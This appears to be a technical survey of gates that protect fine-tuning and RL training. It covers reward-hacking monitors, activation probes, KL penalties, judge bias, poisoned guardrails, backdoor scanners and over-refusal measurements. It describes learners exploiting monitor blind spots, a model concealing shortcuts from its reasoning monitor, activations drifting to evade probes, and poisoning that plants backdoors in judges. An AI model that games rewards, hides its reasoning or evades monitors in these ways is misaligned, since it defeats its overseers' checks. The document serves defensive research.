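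They also tested a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In one, the learner answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using any of four emphatic words, but the monitor recognised only three of them. With a penalty, the learner consistently used the fourth. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested.

A version for supervised training also did well with a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the training examples contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. The trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks when prompted to cheat, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. The results without that prompt were less clear, and the researchers trained each model only once.

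### When to route and when to penalise

GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does. If the learner comes to hack in every attempt, there are no honest attempts left to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Without anchor training, performance fell nearly to zero in two of the toy environments and below the starting model's in a third, although leaving it out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code.

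Routing can also fail to remove hacking if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks has little in common with the undetected ones. The RL experiments used simple rules as monitors, and the researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail. Nobody has shown that GRAFT works in RL with an LLM judge, whose mistakes may be harder to characterise.

The researchers advise weighing the risk that the learner will exploit the monitor against the benefit of learning the task better. A penalty is a good choice when a program can recognise every form of cheating, as in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. Routing makes more sense when the monitor probably misses some forms of cheating. A developer with several monitors can use the most reliable ones for penalties and the others for routing.

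### Using the learner's activations

Advantage modification, which Wu and Tang propose, needs no examples of hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut and the other about doing a task properly, mostly on subjects other than coding. The average difference between a model's activations on the two gives a shortcut direction. The program scores every attempt along it and converts the score to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. If z is positive, the reward becomes

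r′ = r · (1 − α σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. The program makes this change before computing advantages.

At the chosen setting of α = 2, the rule turns the reward of every above-average attempt negative, although the paper describes it as a discount. At α = 1, a hack keeps some of its reward. This difference probably explains why hacking in one model fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2. The rule also takes the reward from honest attempts that score slightly above average, though training without the loophole showed no clear loss of coding ability.

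| Model and method | Hacking | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| *Phi-4-mini* | | |
| No gate | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| *Llama-3.2-3B* | | |
| No gate | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The lead over the judge is modest, and a different judge might reverse it. As described, the method takes the activations from the last token of the prompt, where they would be the same for every attempt at that prompt, so z would always be zero. The actual program presumably takes them from the response.

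Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before the learner had begun to hack. Another model wrote examples of honest work and exploits in their coding environment, and they trained the monitor on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it processed those examples. On 553 responses from a later version of the model that had learned to hack, the monitor flagged every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms.

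They then used the monitor in two ways. Reward shaping lowers the reward for flagged tokens and cancels the test reward for heavily flagged responses. A direct loss penalty adds the monitor's score s to the training loss:

loss = L_RL(θ) + λ s(θ)

With reward shaping, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the learner solved more problems honestly than it did without the monitor. A simple linear probe worked about as well. The monitor still flagged nearly all the known hacks after training with reward shaping, but it no longer flagged them after training with the direct penalty.

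A direct penalty is riskier because its gradient passes through the monitor, so training can adjust the activations specifically to lower the monitor's score. A reward only measures how well an attempt did. Rewards still caused drift in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, so reward shaping is safer but not safe in general. It may have worked here because the monitor's high catch rate left little to gain from hacking, and because the training examples depicted the actual exploits.

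### Limiting drift on the prompt

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a gate that needs no monitor. A language model predicts each token of a prompt while processing it, but RL normally doesn't use those predictions. The method adds a KL penalty that keeps them close to the reference model's predictions without constraining the response.

In three tasks, this method kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Accuracy on the real task was as good or better. Swapping the activations on the prompt between models could transfer or reduce hacking, which suggests that learning to hack partly means learning to interpret the task differently. The method is attractive for a provider because the learner has no verdict to evade. It could still fail if a learner learns to hack without changing how it processes the prompt.

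Wong and colleagues used a weak KL penalty in all their runs, and the learners hacked anyway. Where and how strongly a provider applies the penalty therefore seems to matter.

### Penalising what the learner writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

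*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

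Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this episode as an example of why. A developer who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Not penalising the reasoning may not be enough, since Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors that checked only the outputs may also have led models to obscure their reasoning.

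## Check what the gatekeeper must be trusted for

A guardrail model may recognise bomb recipes reliably and still write poor answers of its own. A monitor may catch most hacks early in a run and few by the end. The word "trusted" is too vague to choose a gatekeeper by, so it helps to split it into six requirements:

- *Accurate verdicts.* The gatekeeper rarely passes harmful examples or flags harmless ones.
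- *Errors that are hard to exploit.* Neither a customer nor the training process can easily take advantage of its mistakes.
- *Sound behaviour.* Its own answers are safe and correct.
- *Coverage.* Its training, prompts or examples include the kinds of harm that matter.
- *Integrity.* Nobody has tampered with it.
- *Lasting validity.* It still works after the learner has changed.

Every gate needs integrity, so the table leaves it out.

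| Gate | Accurate verdicts | Hard-to-exploit errors | Sound behaviour | Coverage | Lasting validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Yes, on prompt and response together | If the customer is malicious | No | Every harm in the file | No, it runs once |
| Re-labelling | Yes, to choose what to replace | If the customer is malicious | Yes, on every prompt it answers | Every harm in the file | No, if it runs once |
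| Loss weights from a guardrail | Yes, on partial responses | If the customer is malicious | Only if a KL term uses a reference model | Every harm in the file | No, if the guardrail is frozen |
| KL penalty on trusted prompts | No | Only through gaps in coverage | Yes, on the prompts used | Prompts like the situations to protect | Little, since the reference is frozen |
| Gradient projection | No | Only through gaps in coverage | Yes, in the trusted answers or reference model | A trusted batch that represents the harm | Yes, so recompute the direction |
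| Gradient routing | Partly, since it tolerates some misses | Less than a penalty does | No | Labelled examples that resemble the missed ones | Yes, in RL |
| Restricted weights | No | Yes, training can use other weights | Yes, in the aligned checkpoint | The weights that safety depends on | Yes, the damage can move |
| Repair | No | If the attacker controls training | Yes, in the model or answers it restores | Prompts and templates used in the repair | No, it acts after training |
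| Release test | Yes, on the finished model's answers | If the customer can retry | No | Every harm and prompt format that matters | Yes, the answers come from a changed model |
| RL monitor | Yes | Yes, the learner trains against it | No | Every kind of hack | Yes |

A provider can therefore use different models for different jobs. A filter can be a small classifier that can't write a sentence, but a re-labeller has to judge and write well. A KL reference doesn't judge outputs, but the penalty preserves its behaviour, including its faults, on the chosen prompts.

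### What a small verified set buys

Many of these gates rely on a few examples that somebody has checked. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) worked out what such examples can do when the rest of the data may be arbitrarily bad. In their semi-verified model, a fraction α of n examples comes from an honest distribution, and an adversary who has seen those examples may choose the rest. The learning algorithm doesn't know which are which, but it also gets k verified examples from the honest distribution.

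If α is a half or less, the untrusted data isn't enough to determine the answer, because the bad half might look exactly like the good half shifted by some large amount. An algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them nearly right, because it can remove bad data that looks very different from the good data, and the bad data that remains can't move the answer far. Choosing from the list then takes a number of verified examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of its length. In one version of the result, the list has at most 40 candidates even if only 5% of the data is honest.

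The general theorem gives each example a convex loss, meaning one whose graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. Write f̄(w) for the average loss of parameters w on honest data, w* for the best parameters, r for the radius of the allowed region and S for the spread of the honest examples' gradients. The untrusted data narrows the search to a small ellipse containing some w with

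f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ constant · S r / √α

For losses that depend on the parameters through a single linear score, one verified example is then usually enough to find a good point in the ellipse. Without the narrowing, the factor r/√α in the error bound would become r√d, where d is the number of parameters. For a rank-8 adapter with 65,536 parameters on one large matrix, √d is 256, while 1/√α is about 4.5 even when only 5% of the data is honest.

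These guarantees don't carry over to fine-tuning a language model, because a neural network's loss isn't convex. The usual way to bound S also needs at least as many honest examples as parameters, and the customer has 9,500. Even for a simple linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues call the bound essentially vacuous, since setting every parameter to zero already gives a loss of only 0.69.

The verified examples must also come from the same distribution as the honest data. A trusted set of refusals doesn't, so it can't show which of the customer's business examples are sound.

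For safety, the theorem's biggest gap is that it limits only the average loss on honest data. A model can do well on invoices and still comply with dangerous requests or respond to a hidden trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a high share of honest data did not protect models. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

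The theory is also unfinished. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that verified examples can be far fewer than the dimensions of the problem, but that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which made the final answers inaccurate. The most practical idea from this work is that a few checked examples may be enough to choose between finished candidates, such as repairs of different strengths, even when they are far too few to train a model.

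### A gatekeeper weaker than the learner

The model a developer trusts most may be an older or smaller one, so its verdicts will sometimes be wrong on material the learner handles easily. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small scorer to predict when a weaker model is right:

1. Have the weak model, the teacher, answer questions with known answers, and mark each answer right or wrong.
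2. Take the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer, and train a small network to predict the mark.
3. Have the teacher answer new questions, and keep the answers that the network scores highest.
4. Train the stronger model, the student, on those answers.

The scorer has only a few layers and uses activations that the teacher computes anyway, so it adds little computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Random" means the student trained on randomly chosen teacher answers, with sampling matched for difficulty in maths.

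| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random | Selected | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

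In general knowledge, selection made a poor teacher almost as useful as an answer key. In one chess setting, it did better than the answer key, partly because some teacher moves that the dataset marked wrong were better than the official solution. In the other, it closed only a small part of the gap.

The scorer needs labelled data, though not from the target task. For the maths experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on easier problems. They measured the scorer's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a right answer scores above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In chess, AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A scorer trained on one multiple-choice test averaged 0.92 on five others with the Qwen teacher, but one trained on chess reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The labelled task can be easier than the target task, but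 apparently it must have the same format.

The averages also hid the scorer's weakness on questions about social situations, where AUC was 0.76 with the Qwen teacher and 0.69 with the OLMo teacher. A quarter of the OLMo answers that the scorer kept on these questions were wrong.

In the general-knowledge tests, the researchers needed the true answers to decide how many answers to keep, because they kept as many as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. More importantly for a gate, nobody was trying to make the teacher err. A provider could train a similar scorer on a guardrail's activations to predict when its "safe" verdicts are right, but an example written to fool the guardrail might fool the scorer too.

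### Judges that favour their own outputs

A copy of the learner is a convenient judge, but *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate work they have just produced too leniently. In one experiment, models wrote software patches and then rated them. When the patch appeared in a new conversation as text from the user, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The bias mostly raised the scores of broken patches.

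In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce this bias. Telling a model that it had written something didn't cause the bias by itself, so the remedy is simply to show the gatekeeper each attempt in a new conversation. The bias was much weaker on text from other models, so testing a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples can make it look better than it is.

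Judges also favour related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four open-weight families judge pairs of answers, with no judge seeing its own. Let P(j, f) be the share of support that judge j gave to family f's answers. Their measure is

bias of family f = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 points. Qwen's bias was the same. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have put Qwen at 16.0 points and made Yi look neutral at −0.4, because Qwen's answers were better. The average bias across families was 6.7 points. Much of it may come from familiarity, since judges found their own family's text easier to predict and tended to prefer predictable text.

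The order of the answers mattered even more, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A provider who uses a judge to compare answers should run each comparison in both orders before worrying about family bias.

With human scores available, a provider can use the regression that Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted to nine judges:

judge's score = a + b · (human score) + γ · (own answer) + λ · (same family's answer)

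The last two terms apply only when the description in brackets is true, so γ and λ measure favouritism between answers that people rated equally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those from their model families, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%.

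This bias can also affect a re-labeller's evaluation of its own student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three models write training answers for copies of the same small students, then judge the trained students. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 compared their Mistral students, each judge's win rate for its own student was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates for that student. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A provider can't tell in advance which pairs are affected, so a model that wrote replacement answers shouldn't also decide whether the finished model passes.

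Adding more judges may help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, so two strong gatekeepers may miss the same examples even if they come from different companies. Most of these studies measured judgements of quality rather than harm, so the size of the bias in a safety filter could be quite different.

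### Tampered gatekeepers

An attacker who can't fool a gatekeeper may be able to corrupt it. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a judge's training data, which tripled the score it gave the attacker's model whenever a trigger appeared. When they poisoned 10% of the training data for guardrails, the guardrails passed more than 80% of toxic prompts as safe. Merging the weights of separately trained judges cut the attack's success rate to almost zero without hurting normal judgements.

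Reward models have the same weakness. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. It proposes finding suspect labels by inspecting a reward model's internal features.

Guardrails that developers keep retraining on newly reported jailbreaks are exposed to data poisoning for longer. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting about 1% of the training data could make such a guardrail miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a chosen feature. In other tests, a poisoned guardrail flagged up to 100% of a chosen class of harmless prompts. A provider who updates a guardrail with examples from customers' files needs to gate that training too.

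Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for downloaded models. The method samples text freely from the suspect model and looks for memorised traces of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the method detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

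Free sampling doesn't always reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than knowing who trained the gatekeeper and on what data.

### Tests before training and warning signs during it

| Requirement | Test before training | Warning sign during training |
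|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts | Measure misses and false alarms on checked examples that resemble the customer's | The share of flagged items departs from what the test predicted |
| Hard-to-exploit errors | Have another model rewrite known harmful examples to get past the gatekeeper, then measure misses again | Approval or reward rises, but human reviews or hidden software tests show no improvement |
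| Sound behaviour | Grade the gatekeeper's own answers under every prompt template, using people and a judge from another family | The learner refuses more harmless requests or shows a trait absent from the customer's data |
| Coverage | Leave one kind of harm out of the trusted set, train a small copy on that harm and see whether the gate still works | Safety falls on the omitted kind of harm but holds on the others |
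| Integrity | Compare a cryptographic hash of the weights with that of the tested copy, and scan downloaded models | Verdicts on a fixed set of texts change, or irrelevant wording flips them |
| Lasting validity | Try the gatekeeper on a copy of the learner that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave | A probe's catch rate falls when the current learner reprocesses known bad examples, or a judge's falls on fresh outputs that people have checked |

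A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the gatekeeper since the test. If an attacker poisoned it earlier, the hash will still match.

Spot-checking the examples a gatekeeper passes is a poor way to measure how many harmful ones it misses. If 39 harmful examples remain among about 9,200, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. Testing the gatekeeper on known harmful examples gives far more information. If it catches all 99 in a representative set, the provider can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3%.

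For choosing a score threshold, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a simpler but looser limit. If a share r̂ of the n checked examples above the threshold are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r̂ + √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

With no errors and δ = 0.05, keeping this limit below 10% takes 150 checked examples, and keeping it below 3% takes 1,665. The paper's demonstration used the lowest threshold that kept the limit under 10%, which retained 16.1% of the data. At that rate, the customer would keep about 1,600 of their 10,000 examples. The formula also assumes the provider fixed the threshold in advance, so someone who tries twenty thresholds on the same checked examples should confirm the chosen threshold on new examples.

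## Compare costs, combine gates and test the result

When several gates meet the trust requirements for the same job, the choice may depend on cost. The table compares their costs on the customer's 10,000 examples, assuming ten epochs, batches of 32, responses of 200 tokens and a LoRA adapter on a learner with 8 billion parameters. A pass is one run of a model over an example or a batch. The counts of flagged examples are for the guardrail in the survey by Huang and colleagues. It misses 7.71% of harmful examples, so it flags 461 of the 500 harmful examples, along with 346 harmless ones, for a total of 807. Figures marked (m) were measured, often on another model or task, and those marked (d) follow from the algorithm.

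| Gate | Gatekeeper passes per example | Extra passes per training step | Extra memory | Trusted examples | Benign learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1, before training (d) | None (d) | None during training (d) | None (d) | 346 examples (d), but no maths accuracy (m) |
| Re-labelling | 1, plus 807 written answers (d) | None (d) | None during training (d) | None (d) | Up to 346 answers in the customer's style (d) |
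| Loss weights (STAR-DSS) | 40, before training (d) | 1 forward on the customer's batch (d) | None with an adapter (d) | None (d) | No maths accuracy (m) |
| Penalty on trusted prompts | 1 per trusted prompt, if stored (d) | 1 forward and 1 backward on a trusted batch (d) | About 5 GB on disk for 100 prompts (d) | 8 to 100 (m) | None on four tasks with SBR (m) |
| Gradient projection | 1 per trusted prompt, if stored (d) | 1 forward and 1 backward on a trusted batch (d) | The same, plus a second gradient (d) | 20 (m) | 0.6 points (m) |
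| Gradient routing | 1, to label it (d) | None (d) | Little (d) | None, but many labelled examples (d) | 5% to 6% more training for equal knowledge (m) |
| Frozen layers | None (d) | None, and the backward pass is shorter (d) | None (d) | None once the layers are known (d) | Little on Llama (m) |
| Repair by distillation | None (d) | None, but 16 minutes afterwards (m) | Two frozen teachers (d) | 250 harmful prompts and 1,250 task examples (m) | None (m) |
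| Judge in RL | 1 per attempt, at every step (d) | None (d) | The judge (d) | Checked responses to set the threshold (d) | None in medical chat (m) |

A KL penalty takes extra compute even when the reference model is the learner with its adapter switched off, because the program still has to run the batch again. Storing the reference model's probabilities avoids the second run, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability, a 200-token response takes about 51 megabytes. That comes to 5 gigabytes for 100 trusted prompts and 512 gigabytes for the customer's whole file.

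Training an adapter on one example takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because the backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights. Ten epochs therefore take as much computation as about 200,000 forward passes. A guardrail with 2 billion parameters uses a quarter as much computation per pass as the learner, so filtering with it adds about 1% to the training computation.

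STAR-DSS needs one guardrail call per chunk, or 40 calls for a 200-token response in chunks of five. The partial responses average half the length of the full response, so scoring adds about 25% to training compute, and the reference passes add another 50%. Projection adds about 100%. If the customer trains for only one epoch, scoring takes about two and a half times as much compute as training.

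Larger chunks don't always save much time. In *Shape it Up!*, going from 5 to 15 tokens per chunk cut the scoring time for 100 maths problems from 0.25 to 0.09 minutes, but the time for 100 harmful examples fell only from 0.43 to 0.35 minutes. Using the 8-billion-parameter Granite guardrail instead of the smaller one would raise the time for the customer's file from 26 minutes to about 70.

### Checking the estimates against measurements

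By this count, projection with ordinary safe answers should take twice as much compute as plain training, and projection with a KL reference should take 2.5 times as much. The first estimate matches what Yi and colleagues measured, but the second is well below their 3.8. The difference probably comes from keeping a separate reference model in memory, which a provider training an adapter can avoid. Using the KL reference also reduces the number of trusted examples needed. With only ten, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with ordinary safe answers.

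Measurements of the same method's overhead can differ. Lisa's developers reported 8.3% more training time, while Yi and colleagues found that Lisa used 2.5 times the memory-time of plain training. A provider should measure overhead on its own system before ruling a gate out.

The compute needed for a repair doesn't grow with the length of the customer's training. *Q-realign* (2026) repairs a model while compressing it for deployment, which added 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.8 fewer than Lisa added. Hardening can take a lot of compute per step but happens only once per base model. One combination of two hardening methods in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) needs about four forward and backward passes for each one in ordinary alignment.

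In RL, the gatekeeper can use more computation than the learner. Wong and colleagues trained on 256 responses per step for 400 steps, so a judge had to read 102,400 responses in each run. Their judge uses about 22 billion weights per token. By the usual rule of thumb, it needed about 1.4 times as much computation to read a response as the 4-billion-parameter learner needed to write it and train on it. A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the learner computes anyway.

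### When a second gate helps

Suppose one guardrail misses 3% of harmful examples, another misses 10%, and the provider drops anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3% of the harmful examples, or 1.5 of the customer's 500. In general, with miss rates a and b and a correlation ρ between the misses, the joint miss rate is

ab + ρ √( a(1 − a) b(1 − b) )

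| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Harmful examples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 0.24 | 1.5% | 8 |
| 0.38 | 2.2% | 11 |
| 0.53, the highest possible here | 3.0% | 15 |

The two middle values are realistic for LLM judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one model trained with different random seeds. These judges compared the quality of answers, so the correlation between guardrails may differ. Even at the lower correlation, five times as many harmful examples get through as would if the errors were independent.

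At the highest correlation, the second guardrail catches nothing that the first one missed, but it still adds false alarms. If each guardrail wrongly flags 3.64% of harmless examples and these errors are independent, the customer loses 679 business examples instead of 346.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. With n equally reliable judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes is roughly

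n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At an error correlation of ρ = 0.24, nine judges are worth about three independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise that above 4.2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth only about two. Choosing accurate judges doesn't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer. A provider also can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement, because judges that make the same mistake agree with each other.

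A second gate is more likely to help if it works in a different way. *Shape it Up!* tested several methods on the all-harmful PureBad file, with and without trusted safe examples in the training data. These are the safety scores on HEx-PHI:

| Method | Alone | With trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.85% | 46.36% |
| Safe LoRA | 5.45% | 38.48% |
| Vaccine | 10.61% | 33.33% |
| Deep Token | 35.76% | 83.94% |
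| Filter | 56.36% | 91.52% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 93.03% |

The filter and the trusted examples worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Plain training left 95.15% of answers unsafe, the filter alone left 43.64% and the trusted examples alone left 53.64%. If each had removed the same share of unsafe answers in combination as it did alone, 24.6% would have remained, but only 8.48% did. The filter removes most of the harmful training, and the trusted examples can then outweigh what remains.

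Some combinations do worse than one gate alone. Adding Safe LoRA or Vaccine to the trusted examples left the model less safe than using the trusted examples alone. Safe LoRA may have removed part of what those examples had taught. But on the 9:1:1 maths mix, adding Safe LoRA raised the score slightly, from 73.94% to 76.36%, so the result depends on the training file.

One gate can also remove data that another needs. STAR-DSS uses the customer's dangerous prompts, most of which a filter would drop first. Nobody seems to have tested the two together, but a provider who wants both should probably keep the flagged prompts and let STAR-DSS lower the weight of the responses to them.

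### From threat to first and second gate

1. If strangers will be able to train the released weights, filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, and don't count on later gates.
2. If the learner writes its own training data, repair the scoring where possible. Then penalise hacks that a program can recognise reliably, and route or screen the rest.
3. If other people supply the data, ask whether a classifier can recognise the harm in a single example. If it can, start with a filter, re-labelling or loss weights. If it can't, start with a penalty on trusted prompts or projection.
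4. Ask whether anyone can exploit the first gate's mistakes. If so, choose a second gate that relies on different evidence. If not, choose the cheapest one that limits the damage from leaks.
5. Test the finished model in every case.

When contamination is accidental, the provider starts with a filter, because its measured error rates should roughly hold and it adds only about 1% to the computation. Filtering alone wasn't enough in the maths mix with the same harmful share, so the provider needs a second gate. The natural choice is to mix in trusted safe examples or replace the flagged responses with safe answers. A provider with neither safe examples nor safe answers could use STAR-DSS alone, which did well on that mix.

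A malicious customer may have disguised the examples well enough to get 170 of them past the filter. A second guardrail would help only until the customer learned to fool both. The provider should therefore rely mainly on projection with a KL penalty on trusted prompts, which remained effective as the harmful share rose and doesn't depend on judging the customer's text.

A filter is still worth adding as the second gate, since it lowers the share of harmful examples and shows when a file is bad enough to reject. No published test covers the two gates together. The provider should also cap the epochs and the learning rate. The trusted prompts should cover more than requests that call for a refusal, because a malicious customer can choose a subtler kind of harm.

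The third case is an RL run with a known loophole, such as the replaceable test function in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. The best remedy is to run the real tests where the learner's code can't reach them. If that isn't possible, a program can flag every response that defines a function with the test function's name.

If the program makes no errors, the break-even penalty is (1 − p) times the reward for passing, where p is the honest success rate. With a success rate of 20% and a reward of 3, the penalty should be above 2.4. For the second gate, the developer can use an LLM judge to look for loopholes that nobody has found yet, then route or screen the attempts it flags. Another monitor that never affects training can show whether hacking has moved elsewhere.

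### Testing a recipe before customers use it

A provider needs to run most of these tests only once for each base model and combination of gates:

1. Compare the defended model with the starting model, an undefended run on the same file, and a run on the file without its known bad examples.
2. Give every restriction or repair a matched control, such as freezing as many other layers or shrinking the update by the same amount.
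3. Try harmful shares of 0%, 5%, 30% and 100%.
4. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
5. Train for at least twice the planned length, then fine-tune the result again on another task.
6. Measure accuracy on the customer's task and on a general test.
7. Count refusals of harmless prompts, including ones that sound dangerous.
8. Score safety in two different ways, and have people read a sample of the disagreements.
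9. Remove one gate at a time to see what each contributes.

A test that varies the harmful share should keep everything else the same. In *Shape it Up!*, AdvBench safety with STAR-DSS stayed above 98% at harmful shares from 0% to 80% and fell to 89.42% at 100%. But the runs up to 80% apparently included trusted safe examples and the run at 100% didn't, so the harmful share may not explain the drop.

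Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results are a good reason to use several seeds and long runs. One of their direct penalties kept hacking low for about 300 steps in all three seeds. By step 720, it had failed in one seed, and several other penalties had failed in all three. Even three successful runs out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%, while ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

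A defence that works in one fine-tuning job can also fail in a later one. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied models that an attacker had prepared to look safe until they were fine-tuned on harmless data. They fine-tuned one such model on maths, then medical questions, then code, applying the defence being tested each time. With the Lisa defence, the model complied with 4.5% of harmful requests after the first job, 1.5% after the second and 23.0% after the third.

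The same experiments show why safety scores need an over-refusal test alongside them. Mixing in safe examples cut compliance with harmful requests to 0.5% or less on three models after the maths training. However, the models then refused 56.0%, 44.0% and 20.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 18.8%, 13.2% and 11.2% before fine-tuning. The second model refused 44.0% of harmless prompts when the safe answers were its own, but 84.4% when they came from an outside dataset.

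Lee, Patil and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each update on stored harmful prompts, and on harmless rewrites of them, before applying it. Their program adds a penalty only if the update would make the model's original refusals less likely on the harmful prompts or more likely on the rewrites. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2.0% or below, and the three models refused only 2.0% to 7.6% of harmless prompts.

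A broken model can also look safe. On the 9:1:1 maths mix in *Shape it Up!*, the model defended with Vaccine scored 91.92% on AdvBench but answered only 0.09% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%.

The last item on the list matters because a part that helps in one setting may hurt in another. Each change Wong and colleagues made to their monitors helped in medical chat, but in biographies, easier problems and screening made the improved probe slightly worse at reducing hacking.

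### What a shared benchmark covers

Published defences are hard to compare because researchers rarely test them on the same data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other method had used. Their toolkit provides seven fine-tuning tasks, including sentiment, maths, dialogue summaries and database queries, with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data. It measures safety by searching for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o-mini rate answers from 1 to 5.

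Their results show why a provider should test with more than one proportion of harmful data. With harmless data, Lisa was less safe than plain training or Vaccine, and up to 39% of its answers to AdvBench contained no refusal phrase. With 30% harmful data, Lisa was the safest of the three. A provider who expects mostly honest customers could reasonably rank these methods differently from one who expects attacks.

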